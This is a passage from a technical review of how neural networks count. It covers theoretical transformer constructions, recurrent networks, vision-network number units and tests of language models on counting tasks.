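The simplest constructions give each symbol a vector at right angles to all the others, so that no symbol contributes to another's count. This requires vectors with at least as many dimensions as there are symbols. The type of attention then determines how many hidden neurons the construction needs:

| How the network mixes tokens | Strategy | Hidden neurons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention with softmax and a start token | Relation-based | 1 |
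| Attention without softmax | Relation-based | 1 |
| Attention with softmax, no start token | Inventory-based | One per symbol |
| Fixed weights that ignore the tokens | Inventory-based | One per symbol |

Softmax without a start token rules out the less resource-intensive strategy because the attention weights always add up to one. The network could add a common "counting" direction to every symbol's vector, but the average would contain the same amount of that direction for every input. A start token avoids this because its vector includes a direction that the counted items' vectors do not.

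Both strategies can be exact on every sequence of the length and alphabet they were built for. A 33rd symbol would require another neuron in inventory-based counting but not in relation-based counting, although it would still need a suitable vector. Neither strategy is a counting procedure in the sense used so far, because neither keeps a running total that advances item by item.

Behrens and colleagues also found signs of both strategies in networks they trained. In one network with two hidden neurons and 99.9% accuracy, the attention weight on the start token varied with the count. When they gave the network's feed-forward part artificial vectors containing more or less of the start token, the predicted count changed with the amount. This is fairly direct evidence that the network used the start token to count. Networks with enough neurons for either strategy may combine the two, and the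 team could not tell which one they used.

### Vocabulary and the size of the vectors

A real language model has far more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its vectors, so the token vectors can't all be at right angles to each other. Yehudai and colleagues study how this affects a model's ability to report how often the last token occurs in a sequence. In their simplest solution, which resembles the inventory, attention builds a histogram with a separate dimension for each token. This is possible if the number of dimensions $d$ is at least the vocabulary size $m$.

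Once $m$ reaches $2d$, the vectors for some pair of symbols must overlap by at least $1/\sqrt{2d-1}$, on a scale where 0 means they are at right angles and 1 means they are identical. With 64 dimensions and 128 symbols, that minimum is about 0.09. If a sequence contains 50 copies of one symbol in that pair, the histogram's count for the other will be wrong by at least 4.4.

Counting is still possible when $d$ is smaller than $m$. Yehudai and colleagues also describe a solution for any vocabulary, in which the last token attends only to itself and its copies. If that token appears seven times, each occurrence gets a weight of 1/7, and the feed-forward network turns 1/7 into 7. That network needs more neurons as sequences get longer, so one of fixed size can't do this at every length. Behrens and colleagues show that softmax can also reduce the effect of overlaps by making the weights on non-matching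 tokens very small. For a fixed sequence length, the number of dimensions then only has to grow with the logarithm of the alphabet size, but the arithmetic has to be more precise.

Yehudai and colleagues prove a more general limit by considering how sharply a network's answer must change. Take the two symbols whose vectors are closest together, say a and b. The network must tell $N$ a's followed by an a from $N$ b's followed by an a. The correct answers differ by $N$, although the inputs are nearly the same. Let $K$ be the most that the answer can change per unit of change in the symbol vectors, and let $R$ be the maximum length of those vectors. For an error below one half on both inputs, the bound requires

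$$K > \frac{(N-1)\left(m^{1/d}-1\right)}{2R}.$$

Doubling the sequence length roughly doubles the required sensitivity. Vocabulary size has a weaker effect. With 64 dimensions, going from 64 symbols to 512 raises the required sensitivity by about 50%. The formula has no jump at $d = m$, so the limit on the histogram solution is not a general threshold for counting.

Their experiments also show a gradual change. Networks with 16, 32 or 64 dimensions made larger errors as the vocabulary grew, until they did no better than guessing the average count. Larger vectors, more layers and more attention heads delayed this. Hou, Zorzi and Testolin (2025), in *Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models*, object that simulations of this effect confounded the number of different tokens in a sequence with its length. The current version of the experiments answers this objection by varying the vocabulary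 at fixed lengths of 50, 100 and 200. But a larger vocabulary also makes each symbol rarer. In a random sequence of 100 tokens, a symbol appears about six times on average with a vocabulary of 16 and about 0.2 times with a vocabulary of 512. Yehudai and colleagues divide the errors by these averages, but this does not fully separate the effect of a large vocabulary from that of small counts.

### Why longer counts cost more

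Length is a problem even with a tiny vocabulary. Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, study a single attention layer that counts the spaces in a text and treats all letters as the same symbol. A boundary token at the end of the text plays the part of the start token. Let $\gamma$ be the weight on this token relative to the weight on one space. When the input contains only spaces, their share of the attention is

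$$\frac{n}{n+\gamma}.$$

When $\gamma = 1$, the boundary token has the remaining $1/(n+1)$, which is the earlier encoding. Each extra space raises the spaces' share by less than the one before. A network that reads the count by multiplying this share by a constant needs these steps to be nearly equal, which a very large $\gamma$ achieves. Multiplying the share by $\gamma$ gives $\gamma n/(n+\gamma)$. For 100 spaces, this is 90.9 with $\gamma = 1{,}000$ and 99.5 with $\gamma = 20{,}000$, which just rounds to 100. For the answer to round correctly, $\gamma$ must grow with the square of the longest length. Each space then changes the share by only about $1/\gamma$, so the network needs larger weights to magnify these tiny differences.

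The cost also depends on *layer normalization*, a standard step that shifts and rescales each vector to a fixed length. Networks often follow it with a learned scale for each dimension. Shaffy and colleagues calculate how large the network's longest vector must be to count correctly up to $L$ after rounding:

| Layer normalization | Required size grows as | Increase for ten times the length |
|---|---|---|
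| After attention, learned scale | $L^{3/4}$ | 5.6 times |
| None | $L$ | 10 times |
| Before attention, learned scale | $L$ | 10 times |
| After attention, fixed scale | $L^{3/2}$ | 32 times |
| Before attention, fixed scale | No size is enough beyond a limit | – |

Normalization after attention removes the vector's length but keeps its direction, so the count becomes an angle along an arc. The arc stays nearly straight for longer than the softmax encoding does, so its steps are more even. A learned scale then provides part of the magnification, which lets each vector be smaller. The limit in the last row depends on a simplification in the model and disappears when the network can learn how to compute its relevance scores, as ordinary transformers do.

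A network can avoid large weights by giving every possible number its own score and choosing the highest. Its codes for the numbers must then be in the right order, but they don't have to be evenly spaced. However, the network must store a separate output vector for each number, and the gap between the highest score and the next highest shrinks as the maximum length grows. In trained networks, the smallest gap fell from about $10^{-3}$ for a maximum length of 100 to $10^{-6}$ for 1,000. The network also has no output for numbers above its maximum, so it is a bounded counter by design.

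### Running totals in recurrent networks

A *recurrent network* reads one token at a time and updates a stored state after each, so it has as many steps as the input has tokens. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, examine which of these networks can keep a total. In an LSTM, a common type, each number in the memory follows the rule

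$$c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + i_t \tilde c_t.$$

Here $f_t$ determines how much of the old value to keep, $\tilde c_t$ is the new value, and $i_t$ determines how much of it to add. When all three are 1, the rule becomes $c_t = c_{t-1} + 1$, which is the counting procedure. Setting $i_t$ to 0 skips a token that should not be counted, and setting $\tilde c_t$ to −1 counts down.

The GRU, a network similar to the LSTM, can't count without limit because it replaces part of its old value with a new one instead of adding to it, and all its values stay between −1 and 1. Simple recurrent networks that squash their state into this range have the same problem, but those that use an unbounded activation function can count. In practice the LSTM also has a limit, because in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 has no effect once the count reaches 16,777,216.

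Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU to recognise rows of $n$ a's followed by the same number of b's, with $n$ up to 100 in training. The LSTM stayed correct up to 256 and then began to accept rows with one b too many. The GRU accepted rows with an extra b when $n$ was above 38, well inside its training range. Some of the LSTM's memory values clearly rose with the a's and fell with the b's, but the steps were slightly uneven. If a network adds 0.99 for each a and subtracts 0.98 for each b, its total is off by half a unit after 50 of each. The LSTM had learned the right kind of mechanism but executed it imperfectly, so its failure at long lengths does not show that it used a heuristic instead.

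A transformer computes each layer for all tokens at once. Shaffy and colleagues note that a running total computed at one token therefore can't be used at the next token until the following layer. A network with 40 layers could pass a literal running total along only about 40 times. This limit does not apply to methods that combine all the items at once, such as the attention encodings.

Some counting problems have solutions that work at every length. One is *parity*, deciding whether the number of 1s in a string is odd. Shaffy and colleagues describe a transformer, constructed by Chiang and Cholak, that is always right but whose output approaches 50–50 as strings get longer. Adding layer normalization keeps its output confident. Suitable weights therefore exist for every length, but a network may not learn them from short examples.

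### What written working adds

A chain of thought gives a transformer something like the recurrent network's loop. The model can write "1" after the first item and "2" after the second, so each pass only has to find the next item and add one to the last written total. Written digits also avoid the problem of shrinking gaps, because "189" and "190" are different text no matter how close their attention codes would be.

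Writing out intermediate steps makes a counting procedure possible, but the model must still find the next item and execute each step correctly. Finding the next item may be hard in a long run of identical tokens, and Barbero and colleagues argue that a chain of thought does not remove the limits they prove. When Yehudai and colleagues asked a small language model to count step by step, it lost its place and wrote down items that were not in the sequence.

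Writing out intermediate steps can also help when the model doesn't keep a running total. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), two models had to find up to ten records of cities and scores in passages of about 10,000 tokens, list them without numbers, and then say how many there were. Qwen3-8B got both the list and the total right for 297 of 300 passages, and Gemma-4-E4B did so for 229. Listing the records replaces a hard count over a long passage with a search and an easy count over a few lines.

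### What weights can express and what training finds

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show how to find them through training. Behrens and colleagues built a relation-based solution by hand for 32 symbols using vectors with only four dimensions, but training never found one that small. They suspect it is hard to learn because it requires very high precision. With the same amount of training, their networks also did worse on sequences of 30 tokens, even at sizes for which a solution exists.

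Researchers usually explain failure on longer inputs by saying that the network learned a heuristic that works only at the training lengths. Shaffy and colleagues suggest that the weights may instead be too small. Training to count up to some length may make them just large enough for that length, in which case no weights of that size could count much longer inputs. The network might then fail even though its method was sound. Shaffy and colleagues present this as a hypothesis for larger models, since their proofs cover a single attention layer.

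Trained networks can also fail to count as far as weights of their size allow. In one experiment, Shaffy and colleagues capped the norm of every trainable vector at 3,000 and trained networks with normalization after attention and a learned scale. Under this cap, their hand-built solution is guaranteed to count correctly on inputs up to length 86,535, but the trained networks did so only up to length 10,000.

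## Networks trained from scratch to count

Training a small network from random weights shows which solution it learns, out of those its weights could express in theory. The experimenter creates every training example, so they know for certain when a test input is longer than any in the training set.

The experimenter can also control what is new about a longer row. A network trained to count only up to 50 may fail on a row of 60 a's because position 60, the answer "60", or a set of 60 items is new to it. Only the size of the set has to do with counting, so a good experiment trains the network on the larger positions and answers in some other way.

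### Counting past the training range

In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, Chang and Bisk (2025) trained transformers with one, two or four layers on rows of 50 letters and tested most of them on rows of 100. At each letter, the network had to output the number of a's so far, so the correct output for "a a a" was 1 2 3. Its earlier answers were not fed back to it, so it could not count by adding one to a written total. They started position numbering at a random point in each training row so that training would include high position numbers.

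Researchers first added the list of numbers from 1 to 100 to the training data. The networks recited the list perfectly, which only requires learning which number follows which, but they got every count above 50 wrong. Some children similarly can recite number words but can't hand over the right number of objects.

Two other tasks taught the higher numbers more effectively. In the helper task, the network counted b's up to 100 but a's only up to 50. Chang and Bisk regard this as a basic check, because training already includes sets of 100. In the shifted-start task, the network counted on from a number at the start of each row, such as 41, 42 and so on after 40. Training included every answer up to 100 but never more than 50 letters, which makes this the strictest test of whether a network can extend counting to larger sets.

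Some tasks tested networks on longer rows but needed no answers beyond those seen in training. In one, the count went back to 0 after 9. In another, rows mixed ten different letters, and the network kept a separate count for each, none of which went above ten. In a final task, the network again kept separate counts, but each went back to 0 after 3.

Chang and Bisk also varied how the networks received position information. Some received none. Others added a sine-wave or learned vector to each token, or used a single number in one dimension. *Rotary* encoding instead rotates the vectors that attention compares, so the scores depend on the distance between tokens. The table gives accuracy beyond the training length for the best of five four-layer networks.

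| Task | None | Sine waves | Learned | Rotary | Single number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number list added | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Helper letter | 100% | 72% | 69% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Shifted start | 46% | 49% | 52% | 99% | 84% |
| Back to 0 after 9 | 12% | 100% | 100% | 12% | 12% |
| Ten letters | 100% | 100% | 100% | 53% | 98% |
| Ten letters, back to 0 after 3 | 92% | 98% | 97% | 40% | 55% |

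No encoding did well on every task. Depth also mattered. No one-layer network got more than about half of the new counts right in the shifted-start task. Chang and Bisk argue that their results undermine the assumption in some theoretical work that counting is a basic operation a transformer can perform in a single layer.

Rotary encoding was the only one to come close to solving the shifted-start task, but Chang and Bisk found that it did much worse on larger jumps in length. A rotary network trained on 50 letters and tested on rows of 200 got 22% of the new counts right, and another that went from 25 to 200 got 11%. These averages don't show where the errors fell. The 22% could come from a network that counted exactly up to about 83 and was always wrong beyond that, or from one whose accuracy declined gradually.

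### Measuring distance instead of counting

The task in which the count went back to 0 after 9 shows how a network can generalize perfectly without counting the letters. In networks with sine-wave or learned positions, Chang and Bisk found that the hidden states formed ten clusters, one for each possible last digit of the position. Attention also concentrated on the first letter. They conclude that the network finds the first letter, subtracts its position from the current position, and reports the remainder after dividing by ten.

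This method measures distance along the row, which equals the number of a's only because the row contains nothing else. If some b's were mixed in, the method should fail for the same reason that halving the number of characters does. The shifted-start rows also contained only one kind of letter, so the rotary network may have been measuring distance too. Chang and Bisk know of no general solution to that task that a transformer could learn.

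Distance doesn't help the network count when a row mixes ten letters. For this case, Chang and Bisk propose a method close to the start-token encoding from theory. If a letter has occurred $k$ times among the first $n$ letters, the network represents $1/n$ and $k/n$ and computes $k$ from them. It needs to recognise the first letter, which serves as a start token, and to attend to matching letters wherever they are. Rotary encoding makes this difficult because position affects every attention score.

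Adding an explicit start token supported this account. One-layer networks without position information improved from 9% to 99.5% on longer rows, while rotary networks improved only from 30% to 68%. Without a start token, networks with rotary encoding or no position information could not learn to count rows of identical letters even within the training range, because attention had no fixed point of reference. With one, they counted every row in that range correctly but got most of the longer ones wrong.

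### Recurrent networks and luck in training

Recurrent networks did much better. Chang and Bisk tested two traditional designs, the simple recurrent network and the LSTM, and three newer ones that are faster to train. These are the best results from networks with one, two or four layers, again on rows longer than those in training.

| Task | Simple | LSTM | S4 | Mamba | RWKV-v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
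| Helper letter | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77% | 100% |
| Shifted start | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 94% |
| Back to 0 after 9 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% | 13% |
| Ten letters | 95% | 100% | 73% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Ten letters, back to 0 after 3 | 100% | 100% | 38% | 61% | 83% |

The LSTM was perfect on every task, even with one layer. Chang and Bisk suspect that the newer designs do worse because they simplify how one state leads to the next, so that a computer can process a whole training sequence at once. Still, a perfect score at 100 letters doesn't show that the LSTM can count indefinitely, since the one Weiss and colleagues trained made mistakes on longer sequences.

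*What they do when in doubt* (2020) reports that LSTM-based networks learned to count perfectly from a single training example. Many rules fit one example, so the preference for counting must have come from the networks' *inductive bias*, the tendency of their design to favour some rules over others that fit the data equally well.

Networks with the same design can learn different solutions, because training starts from random weights. The best of five one-layer RWKV-v6 networks got every new count right in the helper task, but the median network got none. Transformers with single-number positions had a best score of 84% and a median of 31% on the shifted-start task. For each network, Chang and Bisk also chose the point in training when it did best on the longer rows. Their main figures are therefore upper limits, so the low scores are more informative than the high ones.

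### Shortcuts to a step-by-step process

A network can also fail on a row of ordinary length if the row contains an unusual number of items. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied this with *automata*, machines that move between a fixed set of states as they read each symbol. A parity automaton has two states, odd and even, and switches whenever it reads a 1.

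A recurrent network can copy this process one step at a time. Liu and colleagues call a transformer's solution a *shortcut* if the number of layers it needs grows more slowly than the input length. A shortcut in this sense can be exact, so it need not be a heuristic. They prove that every finite-state automaton has a shortcut whose number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

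They then trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best network was right more than 99% of the time on new sequences of the same kind. The networks could not have done this by memorising whole sequences, because they saw at most a million, and even a two-symbol alphabet allows $2^{100}$ sequences of that length.

For parity, a simple shortcut adds up all the 1s in parallel and then looks up whether the total is odd or even. The network may add correctly, but it has to learn separately whether each total is odd or even. Half the symbols in training were 1s on average, so only about one in 3.5 million sequences of length 100 would contain 75 or more 1s. A test sequence can therefore have a total the network has not seen, even if the network was trained on sequences of that length.

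Liu and colleagues found the failures that this account predicts. Accuracy fell as the share of 1s moved away from half, and the networks did badly on totals that were rare in training. They also failed on longer sequences, and random position numbering only partly helped. Liu and colleagues examined the internals of only a few simple networks, so their explanation for parity rests mainly on the pattern of errors.

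An LSTM made no errors on any of these tests, and neither did a transformer that output the state after each symbol and whose attention favoured recent tokens. A transformer can therefore learn the step-by-step rule if its training examples include the steps.

### Number-tuned units in vision networks

Researchers who study the approximate number system have asked whether a network can develop a sense of number from pictures alone. Stoianov and Zorzi (2012), in *Emergence of a 'visual number sense' in hierarchical generative models*, trained a network to reproduce 51,200 pictures containing up to 32 objects of varying size. The pictures had no labels giving the number of objects.

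Stoianov and Zorzi then looked for number detectors among the network's *units*, the elements that compute its values. They measured how each unit's activity depended on the logarithm of the number of objects and on the logarithm of their total area. They classed a unit as a number detector if number had a large effect on its activity and area had almost none. This test separates number from total area, but a unit that passed could still be responding to another feature that grows with number, such as the objects' total edge length.

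A simple classifier then learned to judge from the network's activity whether a picture contained more than 8 objects, or more than 16. It was right for 93% of new pictures. Its errors depended on the ratio between the numbers, as Weber's law predicts, with a Weber fraction of 0.15, similar to that of human adults. Four further sets of pictures controlled for object size, total area, shape and density, and the Weber fraction stayed between 0.13 and 0.17. This is good evidence that the network estimates number without depending on any one of those cues. Stoianov and Zorzi describe a mechanism that never picks out individual objects, and they do not claim that the network counts.

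Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, studied a network trained only to recognise objects in photographs. They showed it 336 pictures of 1 to 30 items, in three sets: dots of random size and spacing, dots with constant total area and density, and various shapes spread over an equal area. They classed a unit as number-selective if its response differed significantly between numbers but not between sets, and if the effect of number did not differ significantly between sets. In the final convolutional layer, 3,601 of 37,632 units (9.6%) met this standard. Their responses peaked at a preferred number and fell away on either side, like those of neurons in monkeys.

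This test has a weakness, because a unit can qualify by showing no significant effect, and small samples make effects hard to detect. Nasr and colleagues used only seven pictures for each number in each set. When Zhang and Wu (2020) repeated the test in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* with 20 pictures instead of seven, about 2% of units qualified, and none did with 80. They also ran the original test on an untrained network with random weights, and 12.8% of its units qualified.

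Zhang and Wu conclude that the number sense was an artefact of the small sample, but chance alone does not explain the result, since only about 1% of the units should have passed if they had responded at random. More likely, many responded to something related to number, and their sensitivity to area or shape was too weak to detect with seven pictures.

Requiring no effect can also be too strict, because with enough pictures even a trivial effect becomes significant. Zhang and Wu's next experiment suggests that this was not the main problem. They trained a network of the same design to name the number of items, and about 60% of its units still qualified with 100 pictures. But when they increased the variation in object size by half, the network's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 64.2%. Units can therefore pass a demanding test of number selectivity on one set of pictures even when the network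 is much less accurate on a slightly different set.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, also found units tuned to number without training, after shuffling the weights of an object-recognition network. They suggest such units may be the origin of the number sense in newborn animals. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* likewise treats the untrained units as a sign that the number sense depends on built-in mechanisms.

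A simpler visual cue, the amount of fine contrast in a picture, could explain some of these results. In *A texture-processing model of the 'visual sense of number'*, Morgan, Raphael and colleagues (2014) showed that a model measuring only this cue could compare numbers of objects at least as well as people. More objects usually mean more edges, and even random filters may respond to edges. The cue should be less reliable in photographs, where the background has edges too. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* reports that groups of units in a trained network represented number in such scenes, while those in an untrained network did not.

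### Measuring the influence of other cues

Since cues such as area and density can't all be held constant at once, researchers can instead measure how much each one affects the answers. In *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020) had 40 people and 144 networks judge which of two pictures had more dots. They varied the number, size and spacing of the dots independently, then used a statistical model to estimate how much each influenced the choices.

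Number influenced people the most, but only 5 of the 40 showed no bias from size or spacing. The networks first learned to reproduce pictures, as in Stoianov and Zorzi's experiment, and a classifier then learned to compare them. After one pass through the training pictures, the networks' choices followed the total perimeter of the dots more closely than their number. After 200 passes, they followed number most closely. Testolin and colleagues calculate that the Weber fraction improved from 0.32 to 0.22.

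The change resembles the difference between four-year-olds and adults. It also shows that a network can move gradually from relying on a heuristic towards relying on number, so asking how much other cues affect it may be more useful than asking whether it has a number sense. But the test pictures came from the same range as the training pictures, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement would carry over to new kinds of objects.

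### New shapes and new objects

In *Cognitive Deficit of Deep Learning in Numerosity*, Wu, Zhang and Shu (2018) trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across a picture, to recognise one to six white circles on a black background. The number of circles was unrelated to their total area. The network was almost perfect on new pictures of the same kind, but it made many errors when the pictures were changed in ways that would not trouble a child.

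| Change to the test pictures | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% more variation in size | 86% |
| Squares instead of circles | 76% |
| Triangles instead of circles | 45% |
| Black circles on white | 42% |
| White rings instead of solid circles | 22% |

The network usually gave too high an answer for triangles and rings, calling a single ring "two" or "three" more than 99% of the time. It may have judged number partly by the total length of the edges, which would raise its answers for these shapes. Compared with a circle of the same area, a square has an outline about 13% longer and a triangle about 29% longer, and a ring has an inner edge as well as an outer one. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation, which assumes that the different shapes had similar areas.

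The network was right for 99% of pictures with six rings, but only because six was the highest answer it could give. Someone who tested it only on those pictures would have concluded that it could count rings.

When Wu and colleagues trained a network on outlines whose total edge length was similar for every number, it identified the number of outlines of varied shapes with at least 79% accuracy for each number from one to six. They also built a small recurrent network with a hand-designed method for finding separate objects, which could recognise small numbers outside the range of the training pictures. They blame the learning method for the original failure, since a suitable network exists.

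Thompson, Sheahan and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot counting with a dual-stream neural network model*, gave a network more of the structure that counting seems to require. The network receives a picture as twelve glimpses, each sharp in the centre and blurred towards the edges. One stream processes the contents of each glimpse and the other receives its location. A recurrent part combines the two into a map of where the items are, and a final layer computes the number from the map. Because the map records places, a second glimpse of the same item need not raise the count, which serves the same purpose as the one-to-one principle in human counting.

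This network and an ordinary convolutional network were both trained on pictures of one to five copies of the letter B, C, D or E. The tests used the letters F, G, H and J, new brightness levels, or both. Networks trained separately on a harder version of the task also had to ignore up to two A's.

| Test pictures | Convolutional | Dual-stream |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar letters and brightness | 99.9% | 99.0% |
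| New brightness | 81.6% | 98.4% |
| New letters | 72.1% | 98.1% |
| Both new | 63.0% | 97.1% |
| Both new, with A's to ignore | 25.5% | 95.5% |

On the version without A's, accuracy with new letters and brightness fell to 48% when the network did not receive the locations of its glimpses, and to 80% when it did not receive their contents. A recurrent network that saw the whole picture every time scored 43%, so recurrence alone was not enough.

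Thompson and colleagues supplied much of this solution themselves. They programmed the glimpses to land on or near every item at least once, and during training they told the network where the items were. They also designed the network so that it can't answer above five. The experiment shows that separating what an item is from where it is can make counting work for new objects, but it doesn't show that a network would learn this method without help.

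The network's units resembled number neurons in monkeys, with broader responses for larger numbers, although its task was to give exact answers. Such tuning therefore does not show whether a network is estimating or enumerating small sets exactly, since it can occur in both cases.

### From small networks to large language models

Small networks are useful for finding causes. Chang and Bisk could change only the position encoding and see whether a solution appeared or disappeared, which would be far too expensive with a full-size language model. But the small networks' failures at 51 items do not predict where a large model will fail. A large model's training text probably includes lists and sets of many lengths, so counting 100 a's may be closer to the helper task than to the shifted-start task. Success would then show that the model can apply a familiar number to a new letter, not that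 it can count beyond the numbers it has learned.

Large models also have many more layers and can write out intermediate steps. Many of them split long numbers into several tokens, which Chang and Bisk deliberately avoided by giving every number its own token. Any of these differences could help or hinder counting, so a large model may lack even a solution that every small network learns.

Another reason for caution is that training depends partly on chance. Five small networks with the same design and training data sometimes learned solutions that generalized very differently. Developers seldom train a full-size model more than once, so researchers usually can't tell whether its way of counting is typical of its design. They have to test the finished model directly. Useful tests drawn from the work on small networks include mixing in other letters and changing the proportion of counted items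 while keeping the input length the same.

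## Do language models make the errors of an estimator?

Researchers can give a trained language model the tests that psychologists give people and compare the mistakes. The spread of an estimator's answers should grow in proportion to the number of items, and the kind of item should make little difference. Hou and colleagues looked for these patterns in five language models, in a study published in December 2025 and revised in January 2026.

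### Naming and producing numbers

In the naming task, a model read a row such as "table table table" and reported how many words it contained. In the production task, it wrote a letter or word a given number of times, much as children hand over objects in the give-N task. The targets were multiples of 10 from 10 to 100. Every word was a single token, so the number of tokens matched the number of items. Letters were harder to control because a model may receive either "M" or "MMMM" as a single token. The models were generally less accurate with letters.

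Each task came with one of four instructions:

- *Explicit counting*: the model must count, and should write numbers or other marks to keep track.
- *Spontaneous counting*: the instructions don't mention how to count.
- *Mental counting*: the model may count "in your mind" but may not write any marks.
- *Forbidden counting*: the model may not count at all.

Telling a model not to count imitates the experiments in which people say "the" with every key press. It is a weaker control, because talking makes silent counting difficult for people, but the instruction doesn't prevent a model from counting.

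The table gives the average error as a percentage of the target, with both tasks combined.

| Model | Explicit | Spontaneous | Mental | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2% | 3% | 4% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 8% | 9% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21% | 69% | 103% | 132% |
| QwQ-32B | 138% | 171% | 90% | 79% |

Undercounting can't produce an average error above 100%, since even an answer of zero is wrong by 100%. Llama and QwQ-32B must sometimes have overshot by a wide margin, probably because they failed to stop writing.

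With explicit counting, production was almost perfect for most models. Among trials with a usable answer, GPT-5 and Gemini made no errors, Llama made one and GPT-4.1 made three. QwQ-32B made 57, but in these it had counted in its working and then miscopied the row into its answer. Naming was much less accurate even with explicit counting, and GPT-5's average error of 5% across the two tasks must have come entirely from naming. If the two tasks had equal numbers of trials, its naming answers were off by about 10% on average.

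Children usually find production harder than naming. For a model that writes a numbered list, production only requires stopping at the right number, while naming also requires keeping its place in a row of identical words. GPT-4.1 once copied a row of u's, counted 32 in its copy and answered 32, which must have been wrong because every target was a multiple of ten. In another trial, it marked off six groups of ten, wrote that there were seven lines and answered 70. Neither an estimator nor someone who occasionally skips an item would typically be off by exactly ten.

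Hou and colleagues report that the models gave exact answers slightly more often with mental counting than with spontaneous or forbidden counting, and suggest that the instruction improved their internal sense of number. The average errors don't support this, because only QwQ-32B had a smaller error with mental counting than with spontaneous counting.

Within the Llama family, accuracy rose from about 10% with 3 billion parameters to 24% with 70 billion. Newer models can be much smaller and still count short lists. In *The Position Curse* (2026), the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 was right every time on lists of up to 20 items, and the 2-billion-parameter version was right 78% of the time.

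### Counting without being asked

Among production trials whose instructions didn't mention counting, Hou and colleagues found only one, by Gemini, in which the model counted systematically. They conclude that none of the models counts spontaneously. But they checked only the production task, because in the naming task they could not tell counting errors from errors in copying the row.

The researchers also looked for counting in the text of the responses. GPT-5 reasons before it replies, and OpenAI does not release that reasoning in full, so a count there would go unnoticed. GPT-5's errors hardly changed with the instructions, which suggests that it may have counted there. When the rows contained varied letters or words instead of one repeated item, GPT-5 was right every time with both explicit and spontaneous counting. The evidence therefore shows that models seldom write a count in their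 replies unless asked, but it does not show that they don't count.

As a control, Hou and colleagues asked GPT-5 thirty times to write a program that counts the letters or words in a string. Only 11 of the programs could count both without further instructions, and 10 of those were always right. So GPT-5 can write a correct counting procedure, but it makes mistakes when it has to find the number itself.

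### How fast the errors grow

GPT and Gemini gave reasonably close answers without visible counting, which Hou and colleagues interpret as a sign of estimation. All five models made larger errors as the target increased, as an estimator would, but a counter who skips items also makes larger errors on longer rows. An estimator's errors grow at a different rate from those of such a counter, but Hou and colleagues did not fit a growth rate to the models' errors.

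Their choice of targets also makes the percentage of exact answers hard to interpret. Suppose an estimator with a Weber fraction of 0.15 prefers round numbers and gives its answer to the nearest ten. Its accuracy on these targets would be far higher than that of an estimator that answers to the nearest whole number:

| Target | Nearest whole number | Nearest ten |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13% | 90% |
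| 50 | 5% | 50% |
| 100 | 3% | 26% |

Targets such as 47 and 83 would remove this advantage.

One pattern does resemble estimation. Llama's answers were too low in naming, and it wrote too many items in production. A single miscalibrated sense of number could cause both errors. If a model represents 60 words as 50, it will answer "50" when shown 60 words and write 60 when asked for 50.

*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* compares the two kinds of error more directly. Twelve groups of models counted 1 to 20 records scattered through a passage, either answering at once or writing out their working first. The paper fitted the scalar variability formula to the immediate answers, and a model in which each step can fail independently to the answers after written working, then used each fit to predict accuracy at counts left out of it. The predictions were typically off by 15.2 percentage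 points for immediate answers but only 3.6 points for answers after written working, which suggests that models writing out their working err much like a counter that occasionally slips.

The immediate answers fit scalar variability less well, because accuracy fell too fast as the number of records grew. In passages of about 1,000 tokens, median accuracy was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and zero for twenty. Under scalar variability, an estimator that is right 30% of the time at ten should be right about 80% of the time at three and 15% at twenty. A tendency to undercount large sets could explain the zero at twenty, so the spread of the answers would be a better test than their accuracy.

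### Hidden states during mental and explicit counting

Hou and colleagues also recorded hidden states from the last layer of Llama 70B while it wrote "apple" the requested number of times. They analyzed these states with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which they vary most.

With mental counting, the main direction accounted for 47% of the variation, and the value along it changed steadily as the model wrote more words. The first two directions together traced a smooth horseshoe. Forbidden counting gave a similar result. With explicit counting, the main direction accounted for only 17%, and the value along it dipped sharply at multiples of ten. Spontaneous counting mixed the two patterns.

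Hou and colleagues conclude that mental counting resembles the accumulator that psychologists propose for animals and people, although the signal is too imprecise to give reliable answers. They suspect that explicit counting uses "surface-level token prediction", in which each written number prompts the next and the model keeps no internal count.

These paths have other explanations. In the production task, the number of apples written so far is also the length of the text, so a state that tracks position would change the same way as one that tracks number. The horseshoe shape is also weak evidence, because principal component analysis often produces it from data that change gradually along a sequence.

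The difference between mental and explicit counting may come partly from the choice of layer. A model prepares its next token in the last layer. With mental counting, that token is nearly always part of another "apple", but with explicit counting it is often a numeral. Changes in the numerals could therefore dominate the analysis even if an earlier layer keeps a steady count.

### Whether reciting numbers is counting

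Even if each written number does prompt the next, the model could still be counting. People also count by reciting a memorised list, and the Tsimane' adults who matched rows of pebbles were exact only within the range of the list they knew. The dips at multiples of ten are also consistent with counting, because people who count their key presses aloud slow down at those numbers too.

To count, a child or a model must not only recite the numbers but also match each one to a single item and stop at the right place. Boni and colleagues found that Tsimane' children could almost always recite past the size of the largest set they could hand over. GPT-5 and Gemini matched each number to one item and stopped correctly in every usable production trial with explicit counting. Language models produce all their output by predicting tokens, so calling the process token prediction doesn't distinguish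 counting from anything else a model writes.

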